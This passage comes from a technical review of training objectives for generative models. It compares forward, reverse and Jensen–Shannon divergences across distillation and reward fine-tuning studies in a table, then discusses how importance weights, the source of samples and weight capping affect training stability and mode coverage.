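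| Xu and colleagues, COYO-700M | Teacher | Jensen–Shannon slightly better than reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon best | Forward KL noisier than Jensen–Shannon |
| Wang and colleagues | Teacher | – | Both KL directions equal on CIFAR-10 | Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared unstable |
| Li and colleagues, DMPO | Target implied by preferences | Higher with reverse KL | Reverse KL higher | – |
| Li and colleagues, TMPO | Target set by reward alone | Higher than earlier methods | Highest GenEval and PickScore | – |

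Neither forward nor reverse KL consistently gives the higher reward. *ROCM* showed that equal coefficients may produce penalties of different strengths. Coverage does not follow the "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" labels either, because the clearest gain for reverse KL was in pass@16.

The source of the samples predicts training stability better than the direction of the KL divergence does. Forward KL tends to be steady when samples from the target are available or, as in token-level distillation, when the target's probability for every token is known. When the samples come from the policy, each one must be weighted by the ratio of its target probability to its policy probability, which has no upper limit. This fits the noisy losses on COYO-700M and the instability that Kruszewski and colleagues saw near the mode-covering end when the reward was not capped.

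Reverse KL needs no importance weights, but it gets no signal from modes the policy has stopped producing. Reward fine-tuning normally uses only samples from the policy, so a trainer who wants better coverage has to store samples from elsewhere, accept noisier gradients or cap the weights. Capping them weakens the correction for the rarest outputs, which a mode-covering divergence is supposed to protect.
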